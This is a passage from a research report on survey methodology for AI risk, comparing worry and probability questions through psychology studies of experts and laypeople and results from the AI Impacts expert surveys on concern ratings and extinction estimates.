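Experimenters have also used real shocks, with a different result. *A shocking experiment* (2007) describes a study in which people made a series of choices between lotteries that could end in electric shocks. The researchers fitted the choices to a formula that Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had proposed in 1992 for how much weight people give to a probability p:

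w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is below 1, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at about 0.69 for monetary losses, which gives a 1% chance a weight of about 4% and a 99% chance a weight of about 95%. Raising the chance from 1% to 99% should therefore multiply the price of avoiding any outcome by roughly 24. The price of avoiding a $20 loss rose 18-fold, which is fairly close, but the price of avoiding the imagined shock rose only 1.4-fold.

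*A shocking experiment*, however, found fitted probability weights for real shocks similar to those from earlier studies of monetary losses, which suggests that people attended to the odds of a shock about as well as to the odds of losing money. The results may differ because Rottenstreich and Hsee gave each person a single probability, whereas people who face a series of lotteries see the odds change. A 1% chance looks small beside a 90% chance but is hard to judge alone. An expert who considers ten AI risks side by side might therefore neglect probability less than one who is asked only about extinction.

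Emotion may not be the reason people's valuations respond weakly to probability. *Valuing Money and Things* points out that a sum of money is already a number, so people can roughly multiply it by a probability, but they have no obvious number for a kiss or a shock. That alone could explain the weak response, and the paper uses this explanation to extend the earlier findings to non-monetary outcomes in general. The explanation also applies to AI. Few researchers have a figure for how bad human extinction or the erosion of democracy would be, so their worry about either might track its probability poorly even if emotion played no part.

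### Words and numbers as measures of risk

In 1996 the psychologists Paul Windschitl and Gary Wells compared two ways of measuring how likely something seems to people. Participants answered either with a number from 0% to 100% or with phrases such as "quite unlikely" and "fairly likely". Verbal answers varied more with the context in which people judged an event, and better predicted their preferences and intentions. Windschitl and Wells suggested that a numerical scale leads people to apply rules and calculate, while words leave more room for intuition.

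They illustrated this with a raffle in a 1998 follow-up. Suppose you hold 21 of the 88 tickets. In one version, the five other players hold 14, 13, 15, 12 and 13 tickets. In the other, they hold 52, 6, 5, 2 and 2. Your chance of winning is 21/88, or about 24%, in both versions. But people felt more confident in the first, where they held the most tickets, than in the second, where one player held more than twice as many as they did. A numerical question gives people a reason to work out the 24%, so their answers hide most of the difference.

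*Words or Numbers?* (2025) cites related research in which people call the most typical outcome "likely" even when its probability is low. A researcher who thinks AI could go wrong in many ways, and gives disinformation a 20% chance, more than any of the others, may feel that "likely" is the right word even though that leaves an 80% chance it won't happen.

So two kinds of likelihood question can reveal the gap between intuition and calculation, even if neither mentions fear. An AI survey with verbal answers may produce a ranking closer to one based on worry. How the survey divides the risks also matters. If it splits misuse of AI into five narrow items but keeps loss of control as one, loss of control may seem more prominent, as the 21 tickets did against several smaller holdings.

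In 2007 Neil Weinstein and colleagues published a study comparing how well felt risk and stated probability predicted whether people got a flu vaccine. They interviewed 428 students and staff at three American universities in autumn, before the vaccine became available. They asked how vulnerable people felt, how strongly they agreed with statements about their chance of catching flu, and how large they thought that chance was. Early the next year they asked who had been vaccinated.

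Answers about feeling at risk had a correlation of 0.44 with vaccination, compared with 0.30 for estimates of the size of the risk and 0.25 for agreement with statements about it. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in vaccination that each measure accounted for, which was about 19% for feeling at risk, 9% for estimates and 6% for agreement with statements.

This study was observational, so it doesn't show that feeling vulnerable caused people to get vaccinated. It also doesn't show that people who felt vulnerable had judged their chance of flu more accurately, since "I feel vulnerable" can also express how bad the illness would be for that person. For AI surveys, this suggests that a worry question may be the better choice if the aim is to predict which risks researchers will work on or sign letters about. Using the answers to judge which harms are likely to happen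 would require a reason to think that feelings are accurate, and vaccination records don't provide one.

### Example odds and answer scales

The framing of a probability question also affects the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting, found the largest such effect in questions about extinction. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, estimated threats to humanity. It also surveyed 912 college graduates. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

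In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of odds. These included a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning over a lifetime, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. They then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk to humanity. The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and was 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

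A chance of 2% is 1 in 50, so the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. The mood effects in the experiments above were all far smaller.

The follow-up changed both the examples and the answer format, so either could explain the result. The examples included several very rare events, which may have led people to give extinction a similarly low probability. A percentage scale encourages whole numbers. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 30 million would have to write 0.0000033%, and might settle for 1% because it feels like the smallest reasonable answer. To separate the two explanations, a surveyor could randomly assign people to one of four versions of the question, which combine either percentages or odds with either common or rare examples.

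People gave far lower estimates when they used odds instead of percentages, but the relative sizes of the estimates changed little. The median for AI-caused extinction was 40% of the median for all extinction with percentages, and 50% with odds. This is only a limited test of ranking, because total extinction risk includes extinction by AI and should never be rated less likely.

Answer formats could affect rankings more when all the risks are small. Suppose a researcher gives three harms chances of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Rounded to whole percentages, all three tie at 0%, though the researcher could still rank them using odds. A worry question might also separate them, and the worry and probability rankings would then differ only because the percentage scale was too coarse.

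The result casts some doubt on the 5% median from AI researchers, since they too may have meant something far smaller. AI Impacts replies in its FAQ that rounding can't explain the figure, because a researcher who thought the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave answers above 10%, which are unlikely to be confused attempts at tiny numbers.

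These are good arguments against rounding, but they are weaker against the possibility that respondents had no number in mind and used the scale to come up with one. AI Impacts also argues that respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines would have come across other rare risks, yet they gave similar or slightly higher answers. But people who find the danger plausible are probably more likely to spend time thinking about it, which could hide a downward correction. As AI Impacts notes, nobody is known to have reproduced the FRI result, and even if somebody did, the lower answers might not be more reliable.

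The tournament gives some reason to think that specialists' numbers are more stable. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither side materially changed the other's views. People who keep their estimates through months of argument are unlikely to be inventing them on the spot. But they were defending numbers they had already given. An experiment that showed experts the lightning and president examples before they gave any numbers would settle the question.

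The way people enter their answers may also affect their estimates. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll in which about 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and others pressed a button that showed a range. The median across all formats was 11% and the mean was 24%, but people who used the buttons gave substantially lower answers. Nathan Young, who helped run the poll, suggested that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers more noticeable and more socially acceptable.

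### Experiments about AI

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned AI experts or laypeople to answer either fear or probability questions about the same list of AI risks.

Some recent experiments partly address this question. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about current harms.

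This change was selective, unlike the general rise that Johnson and Tversky found. It narrowed the gap between the two kinds of AI risk, but participants were still much more concerned about the immediate harms. A larger selective effect could have reversed the order. The headlines also contained claims about what AI might do, so readers may have responded to information as well as to fear. The result also makes it less likely that people have a fixed amount of concern, so that worrying more about extinction must mean worrying less about bias or fraud, although a nomination question forces that trade-off.

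In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms affects people's opinions of it. They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026, and kept 815 responses after excluding people who did poorly on a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages, and answered similar questions again. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while for others the wording was "the mechanisms behind them". Other participants read matching texts about recommendation systems, the software that suggests videos or products.

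The human terms made little or no difference. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, so the result is positive evidence that any immediate effect is small. It suggests that slightly more vivid wording won't change people's views of AI much.

Another 97 people read articles on catastrophic dangers from AI, including a warning that its capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Their views shifted substantially. Hou and colleagues included this group to check that a single session could change opinions at all, so they didn't try to separate the effect of any fear the articles caused from the effect of their arguments. An equally frightening text unrelated to AI, like Johnson and Tversky's stories, would have helped to separate the two. The survey also measured agreement with statements about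 losing control of AI, and did not ask for numerical probabilities.

The survey at Harvard did ask for probabilities, before and after a talk and discussion on AI and extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median rose from 50% to 70%. People answered in bands and the median moved from one band to the next, so the rise may exaggerate how far the typical person moved. People more familiar with the subject tended to move less (correlation of −0.38). If that holds more widely, AI researchers should move less than the public.

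The paper interprets the shifts as people updating their beliefs, partly because those whose estimates rose more also tended to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29). Fear could produce the same pattern, since a frightened person may also feel surer that the danger is real. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, so its data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

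In AI Impacts' poll, participants estimated the chance of disaster, read one of eleven arguments that AI is dangerous, and estimated it again. They also rated how compelling the argument was. One of the eleven was a decoy, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The decoy was worse than most of the real arguments at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated a real argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

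AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and much of the change in people's answers was probably noise. People who used a slider raised and lowered their answers more often, presumably because it is hard to select the same number twice. In an early round that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them.

Noise of this kind makes a small carry-over effect hard to detect. Suppose people's probabilities have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and an experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 5 points would require about 390 people in each group, and detecting one of 1.3 points would require about 5,800. A survey with 2,778 respondents, as in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, could reliably detect a shift of about 2.7 points if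 it were split evenly between two question orders.

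## Studies of experts in other fields

Almost all the participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. AI researchers might react differently, because they know their subject and are used to working with numbers. Psychologists have tested whether expertise makes people less affected by feelings and wording, mainly by studying toxicologists, financial analysts, psychiatrists and professional risk assessors.

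### Fifteen experts and the death statistics

The best-known evidence for an expert advantage comes from *Rating the Risks*. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked 15 professional risk experts and three lay groups of 25 to 40 people each (League of Women Voters members, students, and members of a service club for business people) to score the risk of 30 activities and technologies. They also found technical estimates of yearly US deaths for 25 of the items. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, give the correlation between yearly deaths and each group's risk scores.

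| Group | Correlation with yearly deaths | Share of variation in scores (correlation squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.92 | 85% |
| League of Women Voters | 0.62 | 38% |
| Service club | 0.56 | 31% |
| Students | 0.50 | 25% |

The groups' best-known disagreement was about nuclear power. League members and students ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, the service club ranked it eighth and the experts ranked it twentieth.

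However, all four groups, including the experts, gave similar average ratings on the nine risk characteristics, one of which was dread. Nuclear power was at or near the worst end of every one. Ranking risks by the experts' dread ratings would therefore have put nuclear power near the top, while their risk scores put it in the bottom half. This is an early sign that asking experts about fear can produce a different ranking. But the dread question was whether people in general could think about a risk calmly, so the experts may have been reporting the public's fear rather than their own.

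The experts and laypeople may also have been answering different questions. The instructions asked about the risk of dying across American society, which the experts seem to have read as a request to estimate yearly deaths. Wright and colleagues point out that laypeople may have considered other things, such as whether a risk is voluntary or controllable, and that nobody had told them their answers would be compared with death rates. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item but gave it the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year, so they evidently thought "risk" meant more than the number of deaths.

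The high correlation for experts may therefore show only that they interpreted the question more narrowly. If AI researchers also treat "risk" as a technical term, their answers to a question about risk will be close to a probability ranking. "Worry" has no technical meaning, so experts may answer a question about it more as laypeople do.

### Doubts about the expert advantage

*Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed nine studies that compared experts with the public. It found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. Only one of the studies, the one with 15 experts, had tested accuracy.

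Those 15 included a geographer, a lawyer and a biochemist. Wright and colleagues doubt that anyone could have had expert knowledge of hazards as varied as mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans. AI surveys have the same weakness. A specialist in computer vision may know little about labour markets or virology, but a survey of AI risks can include questions on both.

The 15 experts also gave higher scores than every lay group to 26 of the 30 items, whereas in most of the other studies experts saw less risk than the public did. This may be partly due to the scale. Participants gave the safest item a 10 and scored the others relative to it, so someone who thought the worst item was a thousand times as dangerous had to write 10,000. The experts used a much wider range of numbers, which raised most of their scores.

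Rowe and Wright also argue that social and demographic differences between experts and the public could explain the results of the more recent studies. For example, men tend to give lower risk estimates than women, as they did in the national survey after September 11. If most of a study's experts are men and half of its public sample are women, the experts will probably see less risk even if their training has no effect. Surveys of AI researchers, most of whom are men, have the same problem when journalists compare them with polls of the public.

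*An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) provides a better test of accuracy. It compared life insurance underwriters with university students. Underwriters assess how likely applicants are to die, so they should be good at estimating the chance of death from various causes. Both groups put the causes in roughly the right order but overestimated the probabilities, and the students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. The underwriters did better when they compared two causes and judged how many times more deaths one produced than the other. Even then, both groups underestimated the differences between common and rare causes.

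The overestimates were almost uniform across causes of death, so they changed the level of the estimates much more than the ranking. This mildly supports using experts' probabilities to rank risks. But newspapers and official records give people a rough idea of what kills most often, and no similar record exists for most harms AI might cause.

### Toxicologists and chemicals they dislike

Toxicologists provide some of the best evidence that expertise affects how people judge risk. In 1992 Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Slovic compared 170 members of the Society of Toxicology with 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic summarise the results in *Intuitive Toxicology*. The toxicologists paid much more attention to dose, while the public tended to treat a chemical as either safe or dangerous. Among the public, 40% said they did everything they could to avoid chemicals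 in daily life, and about 30% did not agree that a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10 million was too small to worry about.

Slovic, Peters and colleagues, in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, present this as probability neglect. They suggest that the public has stronger feelings about cancer, so a small exposure seems almost as bad as a large one. But a simpler explanation does not involve emotion. Neil and colleagues found that the public's answers fitted a theory of contamination, in which any contact with a harmful substance does damage. The toxicologists had learned that this theory is false, but someone who believes it will see little difference between doses, however calm they are.

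Despite their training, the toxicologists disagreed sharply about whether animal studies, which their field depends on, can predict effects on people. Those who worked in industry also saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. Industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than their colleagues in animal tests generally, but tended to be less confident when a test suggested that a chemical caused cancer.

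This pattern looks like motivated reasoning, in which people demand better evidence for conclusions they dislike. It could also arise if scientists who already think chemicals are safe are more willing to work for chemical companies.

A recent survey of 166 experts found a similar divide over whether chemical safety assessments should include tests of animal behaviour. The University of Portsmouth's *Scientists agree chemicals can affect behaviour but industry workers more reluctant* (2025) reports that 80% of academics and 91% of government scientists supported such tests, but less than a third of industry scientists did. Yet 97% of all respondents agreed that chemicals can affect the behaviour of wildlife. A survey that asked only about the facts, or only about what to do, would have misrepresented how divided they were. AI researchers at companies and universities could differ in the same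 way, and a survey's results would then depend on how many of each it recruited.

None of these surveys measured feelings directly, but Slovic and his colleagues did in another study, which he has described in several reviews. They asked members of the British Toxicology Society for a quick, intuitive rating of 30 chemical items, such as aspirin, benzene and second-hand smoke, on a scale from bad to good. The toxicologists then judged the risk from a very small exposure to each, less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. Of the 97 toxicologists, 95 saw more risk in the items they had rated as worse, even though one might expect them to rate every risk as close to zero at such low exposures. The median correlation between goodness and risk was −0.50.

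This result is the clearest sign that experts' feelings affect their technical judgments, and because the comparison is within individuals, averaging can't have produced it. But it may have a non-emotional explanation. Many toxicologists think that some carcinogens have no safe dose, so a hundredth of the exposure still carries about a hundredth of the risk, whereas a hundredth of a normal dose of aspirin carries practically none. If the toxicologists also rated carcinogens as bad, which seems likely, the two sets of ratings would be correlated even if feelings didn't affect the second.

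### Familiar and unfamiliar investments

Finance is a useful field for testing the affect heuristic because investors generally demand a higher expected return to hold a riskier asset. An analyst who judges an investment to be both safer and more profitable than others may therefore be relying on a general impression of it.

In a 2000 study by the psychologist Yoav Ganzach, analysts judging unfamiliar assets tended to see the ones they liked as having high returns and low risk, and the ones they disliked as having low returns and high risk. For familiar assets, their judgments of risk and return rose together, as they should. So analysts answering the same questions relied on a general impression only when they lacked more specific knowledge.

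This fits Slovic and colleagues' prediction that people rely on affect most when a question is hard. It also suggests that expertise is narrower than you would expect from a job title. In the same survey, an AI researcher may judge the risk of software errors from experience and the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic from a general impression of AI.

But a general impression need not be an emotion. An analyst who knows only that a country is well governed could reasonably infer that its companies are both safer and more profitable. Ganzach's results show that unfamiliarity makes judgments of risk and return depend on a common source, but not how much of that source is feeling.

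Finance professionals don't necessarily use their field's standard definition of risk. *What drives risk perception* (2020) describes an experiment with 2,213 finance professionals and 4,559 laypeople in nine countries. Participants saw sets of possible investment returns that had the same average but differed in shape. Finance textbooks commonly measure risk by how widely returns are spread around the average, but only skewness, or how lopsided the returns are, systematically affected the professionals' perception of risk. Returns are skewed when, for example, an investment usually makes a small gain but occasionally suffers a large loss. Caring about rare large losses is reasonable, but a surveyor can't assume that experts asked about "risk" will all have the textbook measure in mind.

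### Psychiatrists and the dangerous patient

Forensic psychiatrists and psychologists assess whether patients are likely to become violent, so they have more practice than most people in judging danger. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, tested whether wording still affects their judgments. In one survey, they sent questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law, and 409 replied. The clinicians read summaries of real cases and judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital.

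Clinicians estimating the chance that a patient would harm someone gave lower probabilities when the answer scale had more options for small probabilities. This resembles the effect of the "less than 1%" button in AI Impacts' poll of the public. Teaching the clinicians how to make these estimates did not remove the effect, and neither did asking for frequencies, such as how many of 100 similar patients would harm someone.

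In a further test, the researchers gave clinicians the estimate and varied only its wording. Some clinicians read that "20 out of every 100" patients like Mr Jones would commit an act of violence. Others read that such patients had a "20% chance" of doing so. According to the later review by Slovic and colleagues, 41% of the first group would have refused to discharge him, compared with 21% of the second.

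The two wordings give the same probability, so the clinicians who read the frequency had no extra information. Slovic and colleagues attribute the difference to mental images. In follow-up studies, percentages made people picture one person who was unlikely to hurt anyone, while frequencies made them picture violent patients, such as "Some guy going crazy and killing someone".

Clinicians gave lower average estimates of a patient's risk on a frequency scale than on a probability scale. But at any given estimate, they judged the patient to be a higher risk if they had used the frequency scale. An AI survey that asked how many out of 100 possible futures would end in catastrophe might therefore find lower estimates but more worry than one that asked for a probability.

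*Communicating Violence Risk* followed up this work with 226 clinical psychologists interested in forensic work. If frequencies frighten people by making violence easier to picture, a vivid description of the violence should have the same effect. Both frequencies and vivid descriptions made decisions more cautious, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities.

This is the opposite of what we would expect if experience protected people from vivid wording. Clinicians in forensic facilities probably remember real attacks, and may expect blame if a patient they release kills someone. Either could make them more sensitive to a frightening description. By the same logic, AI researchers who investigate misuse or dangerous behaviour in AI systems might react more strongly to questions about those harms than colleagues who have never seen them.

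The experts here were given a probability, and the vivid version changed how they responded to it, as in Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiment with the imagined shock. This would support the idea that experts rank risks differently by worry than by probability, but it is weaker evidence that fear changes the probabilities they would estimate themselves.

### Worry and probability from the same experts

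Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2000), in *Determinants of Priority for Risk Reduction*, came closer to the comparison needed in AI surveys. They sent a questionnaire to members of the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional association, and 122 replied. Online, 150 non-experts answered a similar questionnaire. For each risk on a list, both groups said how much it worried them, how likely it was to affect them and other people, how bad it would be, how many people it affected, and how much they wanted individuals and the government to do about it.

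The researchers used regression, a method for estimating how much each of several answers contributes to predicting another. In its simplest form, the calculation looks like this:

priority = a + b₁ × probability + b₂ × severity + b₃ × worry

The method sets a and the three b's so that the predictions are as close as possible to the priorities people gave. The number b₃ is the expected difference in priority between two answers that have the same probability and severity but differ by one point of worry. If worry only summarised probability and severity, b₃ should be close to zero.

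Baron and colleagues used this kind of analysis to study why some people want more done about risks in general than others do, and why a given person wants more done about some risks than about others. Worry explained most of the differences between people. Worry and probability were both important in explaining the differences between risks, which are the ones that matter for rankings. So a person could give different priorities to two risks they considered equally likely if one worried them more. Baron and colleagues don't name badness or the number of people affected as a main influence.

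Worry depended largely on how probable people thought a risk was. The experts gave lower probabilities than the non-experts, and people who gave lower probabilities tended to worry less. If AI researchers are similar, their worry and probability rankings should overlap considerably, and differ mostly where something besides probability makes a risk worrying.

Worry ratings may improve the predictions for reasons other than emotion. Probability and severity ratings are rough, and a worry rating may contain information about people's beliefs that the other two missed. A respondent who hesitates between 2% and 10% and writes 5% may express the rest of their uncertainty as worry. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, which a formula that adds the two can't fully represent. If people worry in proportion to expected harm, including worry in the formula will improve its predictions.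 Some survey respondents may also have reported more worry about a risk because they had already decided that the government should act on it.

People worried more about a risk, and gave it higher priority, when they believed experts understood it well. This result goes against the older theory of unknown risks, which associates high perceived risk with poor scientific knowledge. Perhaps people take expert knowledge as a sign that a danger is real. If so, researchers' complaints that nobody understands how advanced AI works could make some people worry less about it.

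Probability does not always influence worry so strongly. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) studied how much people would pay for insurance against unlikely losses. When the chance of a loss was ambiguous, worry mattered much more than people's own probability estimates, and making the loss 1,000 times as likely had almost no effect on what they would pay. The experiment did not focus on experts, but it suggests that the link between worry and probability weakens when every probability is small, as it is for many AI catastrophes.

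Research on biotechnology and climate change has covered parts of the same question. In 2004 the psychologist Lucia Savadori and colleagues compared how Italian experts and members of the public judged applications of biotechnology. The experts saw less risk in all of them, but both groups thought food applications were riskier than medical ones. The experts' risk ratings depended on how harmful and how useful they considered each application. The affect heuristic predicts this link between usefulness and perceived risk, but the researchers did not ask for numerical probabilities alongside worry.

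In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed scientists who had helped write a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, and 92 of them replied. About six in ten expected at least 3°C of warming by the end of the century, and a similar share said they had felt anxiety, grief or other distress about climate change. The survey shows that experts often have strong feelings about their subject, but it covered only one risk, so it can't show whether those feelings would change a ranking.

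### When expert judgment is reliable

Fergus Bolger and George Wright reviewed earlier research and found six studies in which experts performed well and nine in which they performed badly. Wright and colleagues attribute the difference to the task rather than the person. Experts give good probabilities when the question falls within their professional experience, when they can answer on a familiar scale, and when they regularly find out whether they were right.

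Weather forecasters meet all of these conditions. They give probabilities every day, have plenty of data, and soon learn whether it rained. As a result they are well calibrated, meaning it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. A forecaster whose fear of storms inflated their estimates would soon see the error in their record. Feedback can therefore correct errors caused by affect even if no one identifies the cause.

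People can see many outcomes without learning to estimate how often each occurs. Blackjack dealers watch thousands of hands a week, but one study found that they estimated the frequency of different hands no better than laypeople did, probably because they had no reason to keep track. Life insurance underwriters get little feedback, since an applicant may die 20 years into a 25-year policy. Trainees meanwhile learn by matching their seniors' judgments, so the whole profession could share the same mistake.

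Feedback can also mislead when people act on their predictions. Wright and colleagues repeat an example of a waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly and gives them poor service. The customers leave small tips, which seems to prove the waiter right. Similarly, psychiatrists who keep a patient in hospital because they expect violence never learn whether the patient would have been harmless outside.

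The table applies these conditions to four AI risks.

| AI risk | When experts learn the outcome | Past cases to learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Scams that use cloned voices | Within months | Many, though some victims never report them |
| Large-scale job loss | Over years, with AI's share in dispute | Earlier waves of automation |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Possibly never | Natural pandemics and laboratory accidents |
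| Human extinction | Never | None |

Experts can correct their estimates for scams as evidence comes in, but hardly at all for extinction. If affect influences both estimates at first, its influence will therefore last longer in the estimates for extinction. An error that feedback corrects for some risks but not others can change how experts rank them. For extinction, the lasting error could be an overestimate, or an underestimate if a researcher feels little about extinction because it seems distant or abstract.

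Experts judging AI risks face the waiter's problem too. If warnings about a dangerous capability persuade companies to add safeguards and no disaster follows, researchers can disagree about whether the warnings worked or the danger was never real.

The answer scale is a smaller difficulty. AI researchers are comfortable with probabilities, although few regularly estimate the chances of social or political events. Wright and colleagues cite an experiment in which 29 of 36 students were better calibrated when giving probabilities than odds. That result is a reason for caution about the very low extinction estimates that FRI obtained by asking the public for odds. But the students were forecasting ordinary events over a couple of months, such as whether the pound would fall below a dollar, and percentages may work less well for very rare events.

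When feedback is impossible, Wright and colleagues recommend at least making sure that experts' probabilities are consistent with one another. For example, if exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities should add up to 100%. A common approach is to divide a complicated event into steps, estimate the probability of each one and multiply. Wright and colleagues report that in their own experiments, forecasts made this way were no better calibrated than direct estimates. If fear has raised a researcher's estimate for every step, multiplying compounds the error. With four steps that are each 20% too high, the final probability is 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, times what it should be.

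## Concern ratings and extinction probabilities in the AI Impacts surveys

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks published AI researchers how much concern various AI scenarios deserve and how likely AI is to cause human extinction. AI Impacts, a research organisation, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. As of December 2026, the 2024 results do not appear to be out, although AI Impacts described them as "coming soon" in a late-2025 FAQ. The latest published answers therefore date from October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT.

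Some of those answers may be more out of date than others. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but expectations about timing were less stable. In the 2022 survey, researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060. Fourteen months later, in the 2023 survey, that date had moved to 2047.

### Who answered

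For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues emailed everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to keep people's opinions about risk from influencing whether they took part. They received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15% among working addresses. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results in October 2025.

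To keep the survey short, the team gave each person a random selection of the questions. It also wrote several versions of some questions and assigned them at random, so differences in answers between versions should reflect the wording or chance rather than the kind of person who answered.

With a 15% response rate, the respondents may differ from other researchers. For example, people who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. Their underrepresentation probably made little difference to the extinction results, because the median was 5% in both industry and academia. AI Impacts adds that the median was also 5% among researchers who had barely thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for the topic did not produce that figure.

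Grace and colleagues report no similar breakdown of the concern ratings. Those ratings may depend more on who took part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, notes that the survey left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers who publish at those conferences might well have ranked bias higher.

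### How much concern eleven scenarios deserve

About half of the respondents, 1,345 people, rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The options were "no concern", "a little concern", "substantial concern" and "extreme concern". The table follows the order in Grace and colleagues, who sorted the scenarios by how many people chose "extreme". They give the combined share for "substantial" and "extreme" for only six scenarios. For the other five, that share must be between 30% and 71%, because it exceeded 30% for every scenario and none of these five was in the top five.

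| Order by extreme concern | Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| 2 | AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| 3 | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| 4 | AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| 5 | AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
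| 6 | Biased AI systems make unjust situations worse | 30–71% |
| 7 | A powerful AI system with wrongly set goals causes a catastrophe | 30–71% |
| 8 | People spend less time with other people and more with AI | 30–71% |
| 9 | Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| 10 | Powerful AI systems with the wrong goals leave people with less say in decisions | 30–71% |
| 11 | Near-full automation makes people struggle to find meaning | 30–71% |

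The catastrophe caused by wrongly set goals ranked seventh for extreme concern, just behind bias. The combined share of respondents who rated it a substantial or extreme concern was probably close to half. Grace and colleagues' preprint counted six scenarios that a majority rated this way, whereas Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* counted seven. Five of these are the scenarios with combined shares above 70%.

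The two scenarios that ranked highest, false information and the manipulation of opinion, are already happening and seldom kill anyone directly. If dread had determined the ratings, engineered viruses and an AI catastrophe should have come near the top. Engineered viruses also got slightly fewer "extreme" ratings than economic inequality, even though slightly more people thought the viruses deserved at least substantial concern. Dread should have given the viruses more "extreme" ratings, though the difference is small.

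Feelings may still have influenced the ratings. Deepfakes are vivid and immediate, and Loewenstein and colleagues expect such risks to arouse fear. But deepfakes are very likely to cause some harm within thirty years, so a calm researcher who gave weight to probability would rank them high too. The question also asked how much concern each scenario deserved, which people can answer without considering how afraid they are.

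Job loss may have ranked low partly because of the survey's wording. The list has no item about ordinary unemployment, only two about "near-full automation", and both came near the bottom. Grace and colleagues note that 75% of Americans in a Gallup poll expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and suggest that people find more extreme scenarios less likely. A milder item about jobs might have ranked well above ninth.

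### Three questions about extinction

Near the end of the survey, each respondent saw one of three questions about the probability of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit. The table combines results from the preprint and the journal article by Grace and colleagues.

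| Cause and time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second row is odd because people asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a higher median and mean than people asked about extinction from AI advances in general. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Each person saw only one version of the question, so the inconsistency is between groups, not within anyone's answers. The 2022 survey found the same medians of 5% and 10% with much smaller groups.

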